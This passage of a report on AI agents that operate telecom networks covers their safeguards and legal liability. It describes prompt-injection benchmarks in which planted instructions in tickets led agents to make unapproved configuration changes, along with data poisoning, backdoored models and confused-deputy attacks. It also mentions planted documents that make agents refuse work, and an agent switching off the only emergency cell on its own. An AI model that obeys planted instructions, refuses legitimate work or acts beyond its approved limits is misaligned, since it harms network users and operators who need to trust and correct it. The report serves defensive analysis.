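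Bilal and colleagues treat tickets, chat transcripts, outside documents and log lines that users can influence as untrusted. They treat internal procedures and past incident reports as semi-trusted, because these are valuable but may be outdated or altered. An agent may use any of this material as a lead, but it should confirm the lead with independent evidence before proposing a change.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted instructions succeed against agents for network operations. Three small language models each faced 80 attack scenarios. In each scenario, the model received a legitimate task and a ticket, log, alert or similar text containing a planted instruction, then chose one action. Half of the planted instructions were blunt, and the rest imitated plausible workplace messages, for example by claiming an approval that didn't exist. The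 table shows how often the agent took an unsafe action, usually a configuration change that nobody had approved.

| Defence | Blunt instruction | Plausible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Safety rules in the agent's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| Outside text marked as untrusted | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Software that checks the official approval record | 0% | 0% |

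Warnings helped, but their effect varied widely between models. When outside text was marked as untrusted, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in about 1% of the attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 49%. An operator that switches models can't assume its old defences still work.

The rates without a defence probably overstate the danger to a live network. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and an operator would probably use a far more capable one. The tools were mock-ups, and each test ended after one action. The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that attackers can write in tickets but can't alter the approval record.

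*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which planted monitoring data led agents to compromise the cloud systems they were managing. Bilal and colleagues cite this as a direct test on operations agents, and say that much of the other security evidence comes from general-purpose agents. Telecom agents read similar material, so they very likely face the same risk, though attacks on them may succeed at different rates.

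### Input from strangers

An agent that searches social media for upcoming events, as RAN Guardian does, takes input from strangers. False posts could, in principle, make such an agent wrongly predict a crowd, though nothing suggests that anyone has misled RAN Guardian this way.

A made-up event would probably do little damage. The operator would waste some energy or staff time on an empty square, and measurements on the day would show that nobody had come. The damage could be greater if the agent took capacity from a busy area to prepare for the false crowd, or if a post contained an instruction instead of a false date. RAN Guardian's design offers some protection because one agent reads the posts and another makes the changes. That protection is stronger if the first agent can pass on only a date, a place and an attendance estimate, since a free-text summary could include a planted instruction.

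### False measurements and corrupted models

False numbers can also lead an agent to make a harmful change. In the earlier handover example, the agent moves phones from a busy cell to a neighbour that reports 40% load. If the neighbour's load is really 90%, this otherwise sensible decision overloads it. A range check would not catch the false reading, because 40% is a plausible load.

Experiments show that false measurements can steer radio software. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites work in which a malicious xApp corrupted measurement data in the near-real-time RIC and degraded network performance. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) studies false KPI values in the same control loop, and *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) tests manipulated inputs to O-RAN applications. These experiments did not attack a public network, and they targeted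 conventional machine learning. A language-model agent might notice that a reading conflicts with other counters, or it might find a convincing explanation for the false value.

The most detailed list of such threats is in the O-RAN Alliance security group's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers the training data, the model itself, the live inputs and the outputs. An attacker who controls one data source can corrupt a model's training without knowing how the model works. An attacker who knows the model in detail can corrupt it slowly, which makes the change very hard to detect.

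An attacker could also alter the finished model, or a supplier could unknowingly deliver one with hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Such a model could pass every acceptance test, because the tests are unlikely to include that input.

The group also warns about manipulated feedback, which matters for agents that keep learning after installation. Elkael and colleagues built a system that collected fresh data and replaced its own interference predictor without an operator. Their test involved no attacker, but anyone who could distort the fresh data might influence the next predictor as well as the current decision. If the test set also consisted of that false data, the new predictor would appear more accurate.

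According to the threat analysis, manipulated outputs could cause partial or total failure of the equipment that uses them. They could also make the network treat one group of subscribers worse than others, which an operator that watches only for outages would miss.

### From a wrong answer to an outage

False data can do harm even if the agent can't change anything. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines language models that summarise security logs but have no tools. A misleading summary from such a model can still delay the response to an attack. Bilal and colleagues add that planted documents can make an agent refuse to work, which slows the repair of a real fault.

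An agent with write access can change the network based on a false answer without persuading anyone. An attacker can therefore influence an agent that already has permission to use the system that configures base stations, instead of breaking into that system. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem.

Sharma describes how little may prevent a harmful change. A model produces an output, such as "reduce transmit power by 3 dB", management software translates it into a command, and the network executes it. No standard requires a safety check between the output and the command. Individual operators can add their own checks, such as Deutsche Telekom's finite list of permitted actions, but such a list doesn't stop an agent from taking a permitted action for a false reason.

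A ticket that fools the agent may fool an approving engineer too, unless the engineer checks a source that the attacker couldn't write to.

### How the defenders respond

The O-RAN Alliance's threat analysis lists what could go wrong in a network without adequate protection. The 2025 version rates most threats involving xApps and rApps as high risk, often because the Alliance had not yet specified security measures for them. The Alliance has since published many such measures. An update from the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists mandatory requirements, including protecting models from tampering, checking data sources and preventing data poisoning. Suppliers must also sign their applications, and the operator's management system must verify the signature. The security group planned to revise its risk ratings in 2026 to reflect these measures.

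The new requirements should make it much harder for an outsider to alter a model or impersonate a data source, but they do less against someone with legitimate access. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) itself reported that successful attacks on telecom companies by insiders working for nation states increased in 2024. A signature proves which supplier delivered an application, but not that everyone who wrote it was honest. It also doesn't protect against a misleading customer ticket, because tickets are supposed to come from outside.

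In the cloud experiment, software that cleaned the monitoring data before the agents read it blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Bilal and colleagues propose comparing several kinds of evidence, such as logs and performance measurements, and reducing the agent's authority when the sources disagree. They acknowledge that sources can agree and still be wrong, as happened with Telstra's clocks.

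Neither defence would protect the emergency cell in Sharma's example, because nobody tampered with anything and all the readings were true. To prevent that mistake, the operator would need a record of which cells are essential to an area, and a rule protecting them that the agent can't override.

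## What could take the place of approving each step?

An engineer who approves a change confirms that the agent may make it, that the values are sensible, that it will work and that someone can undo it. An operator that drops approval can use a separate safeguard for each of these. Before a change reaches the live network, the operator can limit the agent's permissions and the range of values it may set, test the change in a simulated copy of the network and have it checked independently. The operator can then limit any damage by releasing the change to a few cells, with automatic rollback and a stop control, and later review it for problems the other safeguards missed.

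A hypothetical mistake helps to compare these alternatives. A load-balancing agent tries to move phones out of busy cells across a city by setting a cell individual offset on 1,000 cells. It gets the sign wrong and sends −5 dB instead of +5 dB, so phones stay on the busy cells even longer.

### Limited permissions

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, however badly it reasons. Bilal and colleagues therefore sort tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute, and would give each agent only the tools its job requires. They also advise against giving agents a general command line, and prefer interfaces that each do one thing. Limiting tools in this way is the best protection for functions that the whole network shares, such as timekeeping and routing. It also limits the harm that planted instructions can do. If someone plants an instruction to open a firewall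 in a ticket that the load-balancing agent reads, the agent has no tool for doing so.

Permissions do nothing about the wrong sign, because the agent needs permission to set offsets.

They are also harder to enforce when agents can ask each other for help. An agent without access to a system may ask one that has it, and because a request in ordinary language can be worded in many ways, an agent that refuses one version may accept another. Ericsson would limit agents to a formally defined language in which software can recognise a forbidden request, although this gives up some of the flexibility that made language models attractive.

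### Permitted ranges and rates

A range check compares the requested value with limits that the operator set in advance. Sharma's examples are a transmit power between 0 and 46 dBm, at most five changes to handover policy per minute, and a minimum number of working cells in each area. These checks need little computation and are fast enough for an xApp. They stop absurd values and runaway loops, but they allow an offset of −5 dB because it is a normal value.

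A range can also cover a combination of settings. In the earlier example of phones bouncing between two cells, a rule limiting the sum of the two offsets to 6 dB would have blocked the second agent's change.

A rate limit gives people more time to notice a mistake if it applies to the agent as a whole. Under the limit of five changes per minute, the wrong offset would then take 200 minutes to reach all 1,000 cells, whereas a separate limit for each cell would let the agent change them all in the same minute. The stricter limit need not slow the agent much. T-Mobile's Dynamic CX averaged about one change every 40 seconds at the World Cup fan events, well under five per minute.

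Limits on step size also need a minimum wait between steps. Elkael and colleagues let their agent move a signal target by at most 3 dB per cycle, within a 33 dB range. At roughly one cycle per second, the agent could still cross that range in about 11 seconds.

### A trial in a simulated copy

A digital twin is a software copy of the network, built from its configuration and current state, on which an operator can try a change before making it. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between how realistic a copy is and how large a network it can cover. A mathematical model can work out where thousands of routers would send traffic, but it contains no traffic. A simulator adds traffic in simplified form. An emulator runs the routers' own software and so reproduces its quirks, but it needs far more computing power. A physical laboratory is the most realistic option,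 but it covers the smallest network.

The best-known telecom trial comes from Swisscom, Switzerland's largest operator, and Cisco, which sells network equipment. Swisscom had suffered an outage after a routine change to how routers pass routes between two parts of its network. The new configuration was missing a value that ranks routes, and routers sent traffic in a loop. According to Outshift by Cisco, Cisco's unit for new products, the change had passed all the standard laboratory tests.

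*Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies then replayed the change in a twin. One agent traced which devices and services depended on the two routers involved. A second wrote tests for the risks the first agent found. A third applied the proposed configuration to a copy of the network's latest state and ran a formal verification tool, which analyses the configuration mathematically. The first run's result was "FAILURE". Engineers used the test report to correct the configuration, and the second run passed.

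This was a good demonstration, but the companies that built the system reported it, and it covers one outage whose cause they already knew. Catching that outage was the stated goal of the four-month project. Outshift by Cisco writes that the system "reproduced—and prevented—the exact outage", but it did so only in a replay. The replay also can't measure how often the system would flag harmless changes, which an operator would need to know before letting it block changes.

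Auge and colleagues, also from Cisco and Swisscom, tested their system more broadly, using invented changes of the main types and past incidents from a large operator. It detected 100% of the errors, its tests covered 92% to 96% of what needed checking, and a run took six to seven minutes. Human experts and generative AI judged the results.

At that speed, testing the 10,000 weekly changes from the earlier example would take almost 1,100 hours of computing, or about seven copies of the system running day and night. That is affordable, but agents would make about six other changes during each trial, so each approval would be based on a test of a twin that was already slightly out of date.

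Auge and colleagues propose a design in which a person still makes the final decision, with better evidence. RCR Wireless News reported in July 2026 that Cisco considers human validation one of the requirements for trust in autonomous operations.

A digital twin can reveal only faults in what it copies. Nobody at Telstra had recorded how its time server was set up, so a twin built from the company's records would have shown the wrong clock working normally. At Rogers, a twin that only calculated routes might not have shown the core routers running out of capacity. The FCC recommends testing in an environment that simulates the load as well as the network. A twin would catch the reversed offset only if it simulated phones moving between cells, which a routing model doesn't do.

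### Independent checking

An independent check tests whether a proposed change is safe without relying on the agent's own reasoning. For routers, the strongest version is a formal check of a few properties. Bilal and colleagues list four: traffic reaches its destination, traffic that must be kept separate stays separate, traffic passes through any required point such as a firewall, and no route visits the same device twice. The Swisscom loop violated the last of these. A persuasive ticket has no effect on such a check. However, the check covers only the properties on its list, and it can be wrong if its information about the network is out of date.

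Sometimes two changes pass every check but send traffic along different routes. The checks show that both are permitted, but not which one the operator wants, so Bilal and colleagues would have the agent ask a person.

Few formal checks exist for radio settings, where a change is usually better or worse rather than right or wrong. An operator might use one or more other language models to check these changes. If three independent checkers each catch 80% of bad changes, 0.8% of bad changes get through when all three must approve a change, and 10.4% when two approvals are enough.

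Language models don't make their mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate voters who erred independently would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel did only 0.2 percentage points better than its best member.

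Kohli expresses this as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With $\bar\phi = 0.39$, nine models count as about 2.2 independent votes, and three would count as about 1.7.

These figures may not carry over to network changes, because the test used language questions on which people often disagree and the panel included models as old as GPT-4o. But better models won't necessarily share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. An operator would probably gain more from mixing methods, such as a model, fixed rules and a simulation, than from adding a third model.

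### Scoring each change: Guard Rail Validation

Checking every change this thoroughly would be slow. Sharma's proposal from July 2026, called Guard Rail Validation, scores how risky each change is and picks the check to match. The management system intercepts an agent's decision before it becomes a command and calculates

$$S = \text{scope} + \text{action} + 1.5 \times \text{service} + \text{autonomy} + \text{reversibility} + 1.5 \times \text{pattern}$$

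- Scope runs from 1 for a single piece of equipment to 4 for the whole network.
- Action runs from 0 for reading data to 4 for a shutdown. Adjusting a setting counts 1 and deactivating something counts 3.
- Service is 1 for simple connected devices, 2 for ordinary broadband, 3 for services that need very high reliability and 4 for emergency services.
- Autonomy is 2 for an agent that acts alone.
- Reversibility is 0 if the operator can undo the change at once, 1 if undoing it takes time and 2 if nobody can undo it.
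- Pattern is 0 normally, 1 if the agent keeps changing the same setting, and 2 if it reverses itself or many agents change the same thing.

A change that scores 0 to 4 goes ahead, and the system logs it. At 5 to 8, the change must pass a range check. At 9 to 12, one independent checker must agree. At 13 or above, at least two of three checkers must agree, or all three if the change affects an emergency service.

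The first row of the table shows how Sharma scores switching off the idle cell from the earlier example, which is the only cell with emergency coverage in its area. The other rows apply the same weights to changes that an agent acting alone makes to ordinary broadband cells.

| Change | Scope | Action | Service × 1.5 | Autonomy | Reversibility | Pattern × 1.5 | Total | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
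| Switch off the only emergency cell | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | Three checkers, all must agree |
| Switch off an ordinary cell | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | One checker |
| Adjust one cell's handover offset | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Range check |
| Adjust it again in the opposite direction | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | One checker |
| Change the handover default across the network | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | One checker |

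In Sharma's example, a rule-based checker approves switching off the emergency cell because it has no load. A trained model flags the change because the area has no other emergency coverage, and a third checker flags it because it would break a commitment to minimum coverage. The system blocks the change and notifies the operator.

Sensibly, the system looks up what kind of action an agent has requested instead of accepting the agent's label, so the agent can't pass off a shutdown as a harmless query. The system also doesn't let an agent check its own decision.

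### How well would the scoring work?

The emergency cell gets the lowest score in the top class, so small differences in how an operator fills in the categories could change the outcome. If the operator counts switching a cell back on as immediate, the total falls to 12 and a single checker decides. If that checker considers only load, the cell is switched off. In a network without slices, the service score defaults to the one for ordinary broadband, so the same cell scores 10 even if it is the only one people in the area can use to call for help.

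The weights also understate blast radius. Changing a default across the whole network scores only three points more than changing one cell, and the same as switching off one ordinary cell, even though the expected damage grows in proportion to the number of cells. The scoring handles the reversed offset even worse, because if the agent submits it as 1,000 separate changes, each scores 7 and passes its range check.

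If the operator hasn't defined a range for a setting, a change to it counts as passing, with a note in the log. Deleting a routing filter on several routers, as Rogers's staff did, could score 8 under the default weights. If no range were defined for filters, the deletion would proceed without being stopped.

Sharma's rules for missing checkers appear to contradict each other. One rule requires the system to refer any change in the top two classes to a person if the checkers haven't reached consensus. Other rules reduce the requirement from one checker to a range check if no suitably different checker is available, and from three checkers to one if too few respond. Under these weaker rules, if a fault cut off both objecting checkers, the one that agreed would decide what happens to the emergency cell. An operator should adopt the stricter rule, since checkers are most likely to be unreachable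 when the network is already in trouble.

The system can't catch most conflicts between agents. It compares a decision only with others that are still waiting, and only if they concern the same equipment and directly contradict each other. It would not have flagged the two offsets that made phones bounce, because they were on different cells and both positive.

Fast controllers get weaker checks because they can't wait for outside checkers. An xApp's decision gets only a range check against a local copy of the rules, and any decision outside the allowed range goes to the slower system for a full review. The search for suspicious patterns happens after the xApp acts.

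Sharma presents no experiments, so nobody knows how often the system would stop bad changes or block good ones. The proposal recommends running it in logging mode first, where it scores changes without blocking any. An operator could then compare the scores with what happened after each change, which would be an easy and useful test.

The emergency cell may not need scoring. Sharma suggests a simple rule for operators without advanced checkers: never switch off the last cell that serves an emergency slice. That rule would have kept the cell on whatever its score. But both the rule and the score depend on an accurate record of which cells carry emergency service.

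### A few cells first

If an agent releases a change to only a few cells at first, it tests the change on the real network and can expose problems that no model includes. This is probably the best defence against the reversed offset. If the agent starts with 10 cells, it should soon find that the busy ones are still busy, and stop. If a worse mistake took cells out of service for 15 minutes, starting with 10 cells would limit the loss to 150 cell-minutes, compared with 15,000 if the agent changed 1,000 cells at once.

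Changing only some cells also produces better evidence than operators have published so far. An operator that changes 10 cells and leaves 10 similar ones alone can separate the effect of the change from the effects of the weather or the time of day.

The weakness is that 10 cells may not be typical. Suppose a change fails only on cells with a certain software version, and 2% of cells have it. The chance that a random trial of $m$ cells includes at least one of them is

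$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^m$$

which is 18% for 10 cells. The operator would need about 150 cells to reach 95%. It could do better by choosing cells deliberately, with at least one of each equipment type, but then it has to know which differences count. Timing can mislead as well. A trial at 3 a.m. shows little about the rush hour.

Some changes to one device can disrupt many others. Removing a filter on one router can flood others with routing information, and the wrong time from one clock can spread to the rest of the network. Trying such a change on a few devices first doesn't contain its effects, so it needs more scrutiny beforehand.

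A change that is safe once complete can also be unsafe halfway. Bilal and colleagues want the required properties to hold throughout a rollout. In the first handover example, the agent needs an offset of +5 dB in one direction and −5 dB in the other. If it sets the +5 first, phones may flip back and forth until the second command arrives. If it sets the −5 first, the gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning temporarily widens to 11 dB. Some phones may then stay too long on a weak cell, but they won't flip back and forth.

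### Automatic rollback

Automatic rollback restores the old settings when something gets worse, without waiting for a person to work out why. It would undo the reversed offset quickly and completely.

An agent that accidentally cuts its management link to a router, the connection that carries commands to the equipment, can't send the command to undo the mistake. Rogers's engineers faced a similar problem when their core network failed and took the management network down with it.

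NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, solves part of this with a "confirmed commit", whose rules appear in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013). The device applies the new configuration and starts a timer, 600 seconds by default. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device restores the old configuration without needing another message. It normally does the same if the session breaks off or the device restarts. According to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, this restores access if a change has locked the operator out.

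The timer helps only if the agent recognises the harm before the timer runs out. At Telstra, an hour and a half passed between the server's return and the first flood of alarms. An agent with a ten-minute timer would have seen nothing wrong and confirmed the change. Once a change is confirmed, the device no longer reverts by itself, and someone has to undo it with a new change.

Rollback also restores settings, not service. At AT&T, the flood of reconnecting phones delayed full service for hours after staff had reversed the change.

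When several agents change settings, undoing one change can make things worse. In the earlier conflict, the load agent responded to a higher hysteresis by increasing the offset, which left phones bouncing within a band of 1 dB. If software rolls back only the hysteresis increase, that band grows to 3 dB. The software needs to track which later changes depended on the one it is undoing, and roll those back too.

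Rogers has improved its automatic rollback since the outage. Xona Partners advises operators to limit the number of changes in each maintenance window, but that advice is hard to apply to agents that make a change every minute.

### A stop control

A stop control lets staff halt an agent that is misbehaving in a way no rule anticipated. Someone has to notice the problem and act faster than the damage spreads. AT&T's network went down in three minutes, too fast for a person to intervene, but the reversed offset, at five cells per minute, leaves plenty of time.

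Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done, and can cause new problems. If staff halt an energy-saving agent at 4 a.m., the carriers it put to sleep are still off when people leave for work. If they halt an agent in the middle of a multi-step repair, the network may be in a worse state than if the repair had finished or never started. A good stop control includes a plan for what happens next, such as waking all carriers or letting the current step finish.

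Sharma notes that the existing 3GPP control switches off everything an AI function produces and cannot block only one unsafe decision. Staff may hesitate to use it during an event, when the same agent is also doing useful work. A stop control also has to work when the network is down, so it would need a separate management network and backup connections from other companies, as Rogers now has.

Software can apply some stopping rules faster than people can. Bilal and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to stop when it runs out of time or permitted tool calls, lacks required evidence, fails a check, or keeps getting contradictory readings. They warn that these rules guarantee a stop only if every round uses up some of the budget. Otherwise, an agent that keeps submitting empty plans might run forever.

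### Review afterwards

Reviewing changes after they take effect can't protect the first customers affected, but it can reveal gradual problems that wouldn't show up in any single check, such as an agent lowering a speed target a little every week.

Even a small random review is good at finding correlated errors. Suppose an engineer checks 100 of the week's 10,000 changes at random. At five minutes each, this takes about one working day, compared with 21 full-time staff to check everything. If ten scattered changes are wrong each week, the engineer will find one only about every ten weeks, but scattered errors do little damage. The reversed offset accounts for 1,000 of the changes, so the sample will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 40,000.

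The engineer still has to recognise −5 dB as wrong, which is hard without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Ericsson proposes that agents record the reason for each action and the result they expect. If an agent logs "move phones to the neighbouring cell" but the neighbour's load didn't rise, the mistake is obvious, and software can find it without an engineer. The log in Sharma's design also records the scores, each checker's answer and the final decision.

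### Tying authority to evidence

No operator needs every safeguard for every agent. Bilal and colleagues propose an "assurance contract" that sets out what an agent must have at each degree of authority:

$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)$$

The four authority levels correspond roughly to reading, recommending, acting after approval and acting alone. For level $k$, $T_k$ is the set of tools the agent may use, $R_k$ is the evidence it must collect, $G_k$ is the set of checks it can't bypass, $U_k$ covers rollout, rollback and records, and $B_k$ limits its time, cost and risk. An agent meets the contract only if its record shows that it complied on every action.

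| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Checks | Rollout and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summarise | Sources for each observation | Privacy and citation rules | Summary and record of queries |
| Analyst | Also diagnostic tools | Competing explanations, checked for contradictions | Stopping rules, referral to staff | Report that includes rejected explanations |
| Planner–executor | Also a few approved ways to make changes | The exact change, its risk and proof that rollback is ready | Operator policy, network properties, human review | Staged rollout, then a period of observation |
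| Closed loop | Changes within a narrow set of actions | Continuous monitoring, what triggered the action, signs of recovery | Strict limits, automatic rollback, regular audits | Signed log of every action |

In the earlier fault, someone had shut down two ports on the switch BoardLeaf-01. At the planner–executor level, the agent would have to show the configuration lines that shut the ports and look for a reason for the shutdown. A separate tool would check that reopening them wouldn't create a loop. The agent would then open one port, observe the result and open the other, with a timer ready to restore the old settings. The engineer would review a single package with the change, the completed checks, the rollout plan and links to the evidence, which takes far less time than reading the agent's whole conversation.

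Bilal and colleagues suggest using a risk score to decide when a change needs more scrutiny. The score rises with how much of the network the change could affect, how different it is from changes known to be safe, and how little of it the tests have covered. This would handle the Rogers upgrade better than the company's algorithm did. Deleting the filter was unlike the earlier phases, and nobody had tested it in a laboratory, so the score should have gone up instead of down. However, the operator chooses the weights, and bad choices would bring back the problems with Sharma's score.

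The contract is a proposal too. In their review, Bilal and colleagues found no system that had shown broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, so nobody has tested the bottom row of the table as a whole.

Strict evidence rules would also take away much of the gain, at least at first. In CTBench, a contract that required every check on the experts' lists would have sent 47 of GPT-5.5's 60 correct root-cause diagnoses to an engineer. To shorten these lists, an operator would first have to find out which checks separate right answers from wrong ones.

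## Who is responsible for an agent's change, and what do the rules require?

Suppose an energy-saving agent switches off the only cell covering a village at 2 a.m. because nobody is using it. For 40 minutes, nobody there can reach the emergency services by mobile phone. The operator bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's language model. No engineer approved the change. All three companies contributed to the mistake, but the telecom regulator would normally pursue only the operator.

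### Who answers to whom

An operator keeps its legal duty when it hands work to a contractor or an agent. On 25 June 2025, customers of the British operator Three lost voice service across the country. Three blamed a spike in traffic "triggered by a third-party software configuration change" (City AM, *Ofcom targets BT and Three as summer outages exposed emergency call risk*), but the UK regulator still opened its case against Three (Ofcom, *Investigation into Three following voice service outage on 25 June 2025*, 2025). In Australia, Nokia's staff did the firewall work that blocked emergency calls, and the regulator took the operator, Optus, to court.

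Customers' contracts are also with the operator, so they would seek refunds from it. Someone injured because an emergency call failed might also have a claim against the vendor or the model company under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. They would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

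The operator can then try to recover its losses from the vendor, as far as their contract allows. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability. Suppose a larger outage costs the operator €20 million, the vendor's liability is capped at €2 million, and the model company owes the vendor at most €200,000. The operator then bears €18 million, the vendor €1.8 million and the model company €200,000, or 1% of the total. With caps like these, the suppliers have much less financial reason than the operator to prevent a rare, large failure.

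The companies would also argue about whose mistake it was. The operator may have left emergency coverage out of the agent's goal, the vendor may have omitted a check, or the model may have misread a correct instruction. The companies may be unable to tell which happened without a good record of the decision.

### Is a network agent "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Sharma, who designed Guard Rail Validation partly to meet those duties, writes that AI managing critical telecom infrastructure is "likely high-risk" under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That claim is too strong for most of the agents that operators have described.

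Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A public mobile network can qualify as such infrastructure because the Act takes its list from an EU directive that includes providers of public communications networks. It is harder to determine whether the agent is a safety component, which Recital 55 describes as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property.

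In May 2026 the Commission published its interpretation, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, finds three conditions in the draft, all of which must hold:

- The provider intends the system to be a safety component.
- The system is for managing and operating one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
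- The government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity", meaning one that provides an essential service.

An operator doesn't have to tell its vendor about that designation. It can instead ask for a compliant product in its purchasing documents, so the vendor may not know for certain whether its agent is high-risk.

In its worked examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises the network or predicts its load as outside the category, because these uses have no direct safety function. The only digital infrastructure example inside the category is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. On this reading, RAN Guardian and most agents that diagnose faults would also fall outside the category.

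The energy-saving agent is a harder case because of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component. The regulation's next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety". The exception might apply to the energy-saving agent because its failure could leave a village unable to call an ambulance.

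The vendor could reasonably argue that Annex III covers systems *intended* as safety components, and that it intended this one to save electricity. It could also argue that the agent didn't malfunction in the ordinary sense, since it correctly found an idle cell and switched it off as designed. But the Commission treats one traffic-control system as high-risk partly because its failure could obstruct ambulances, and blocking the call for an ambulance seems at least as serious.

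The examples are also inconsistent about whether acting without a human affects whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on that classification. Yet the Commission excludes one tool for electricity grids partly because it only warns the control centre and doesn't act by itself, and it excludes a traffic-flow tool for a similar reason. That reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent that reconfigures cells without approval.

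The case for high-risk status may be stronger for an AI guardrail than for the agent it checks. If an operator installs the guardrail to prevent the loss of emergency coverage, its stated purpose is to protect people. A narrow reading might still exclude it, because the draft guidelines emphasise physical protection of the infrastructure. A fixed rule such as "never switch off the last emergency cell" would probably avoid the issue, since the Act's definition of AI doesn't cover simple rules that people wrote.

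The Act also classes some AI as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The amending regulation excludes AI in radio equipment from this category if the equipment needs that assessment only because of risks that don't affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

An agent that tunes ordinary cells is probably not high-risk, but one that can remove an area's only emergency coverage might be, and only a court can settle the question. The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026, and Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that they aren't binding, although regulators will probably use them as a benchmark.

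### What high-risk status would require

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Companies that use such a system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs of changes to a network. Telstra's workaround with the GPS card was about nine months old when it led to the outage. If an agent had introduced the workaround, the operator could have deleted the log before the outage without breaking the six-month rule.

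Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As Sharma summarises it, they must be able to interpret and override the output, and stop the system with "a stop button or similar procedure". The article also mentions automation bias, and says that how strict the oversight must be depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each step. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by physical features, such as face recognition. An operator could therefore let a high-risk agent act alone if staff had a real chance to intervene. A stop button wouldn't give them that chance if an outage developed as fast as AT&T's. For changes that could cause such an outage, the operator would also need to limit in advance what the agent can do.

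Both articles start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as first planned. The amending regulation also largely exempts systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. RAN Guardian has run since 2025, so it would probably be exempt even if it were high-risk.

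The exemption may not last long for agents built on language models. Suppliers replace these models often, and a new model can change which actions the agent takes. It is unclear whether that counts as a significant change in design. If it does, an operator might delay switching to a safer model to avoid new duties.

Companies preparing for 2027 also have little technical detail to work from. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one of the expected standards, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

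### When the vendor and the model company are different firms

The Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. In the village example, that would be the agent's vendor. An operator that builds its own agent is the provider as well as the user. An operator can also become the provider if it puts a system sold for another purpose to a high-risk use.

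The provider needs information from the model company to do this job. The amending regulation requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider will get, and it adds fines for failing to do so. If an operator turns a bought system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the operator about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and give the operator access for testing.

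A supplier can avoid this second duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of very flexible agents have another reason to exclude high-risk uses. According to Jones Day, the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if such uses are reasonably foreseeable and the supplier hasn't expressly and consistently excluded them. An operator should therefore check the terms of both its agent and the model inside it. Otherwise it may find after an outage that the model company had prohibited the use and owes it no help.

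The companies may also have different supervisory authorities. Under the amendments, the EU's AI Office generally supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model. National authorities would normally supervise the village agent, because its vendor and the model company are separate firms.

These duties to share information apply only if the agent is high-risk. For most network agents, the operator has to negotiate the same access in its own contracts.

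### What telecom law already requires

Telecom law covers failed calls whatever caused them. In the UK, Ofcom says operators must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to reduce the risk of anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. They must also prepare for such events, limit the harm and report outages above certain thresholds. These duties are in the security provisions of the Communications Act, but they cover accidents as well as attacks.

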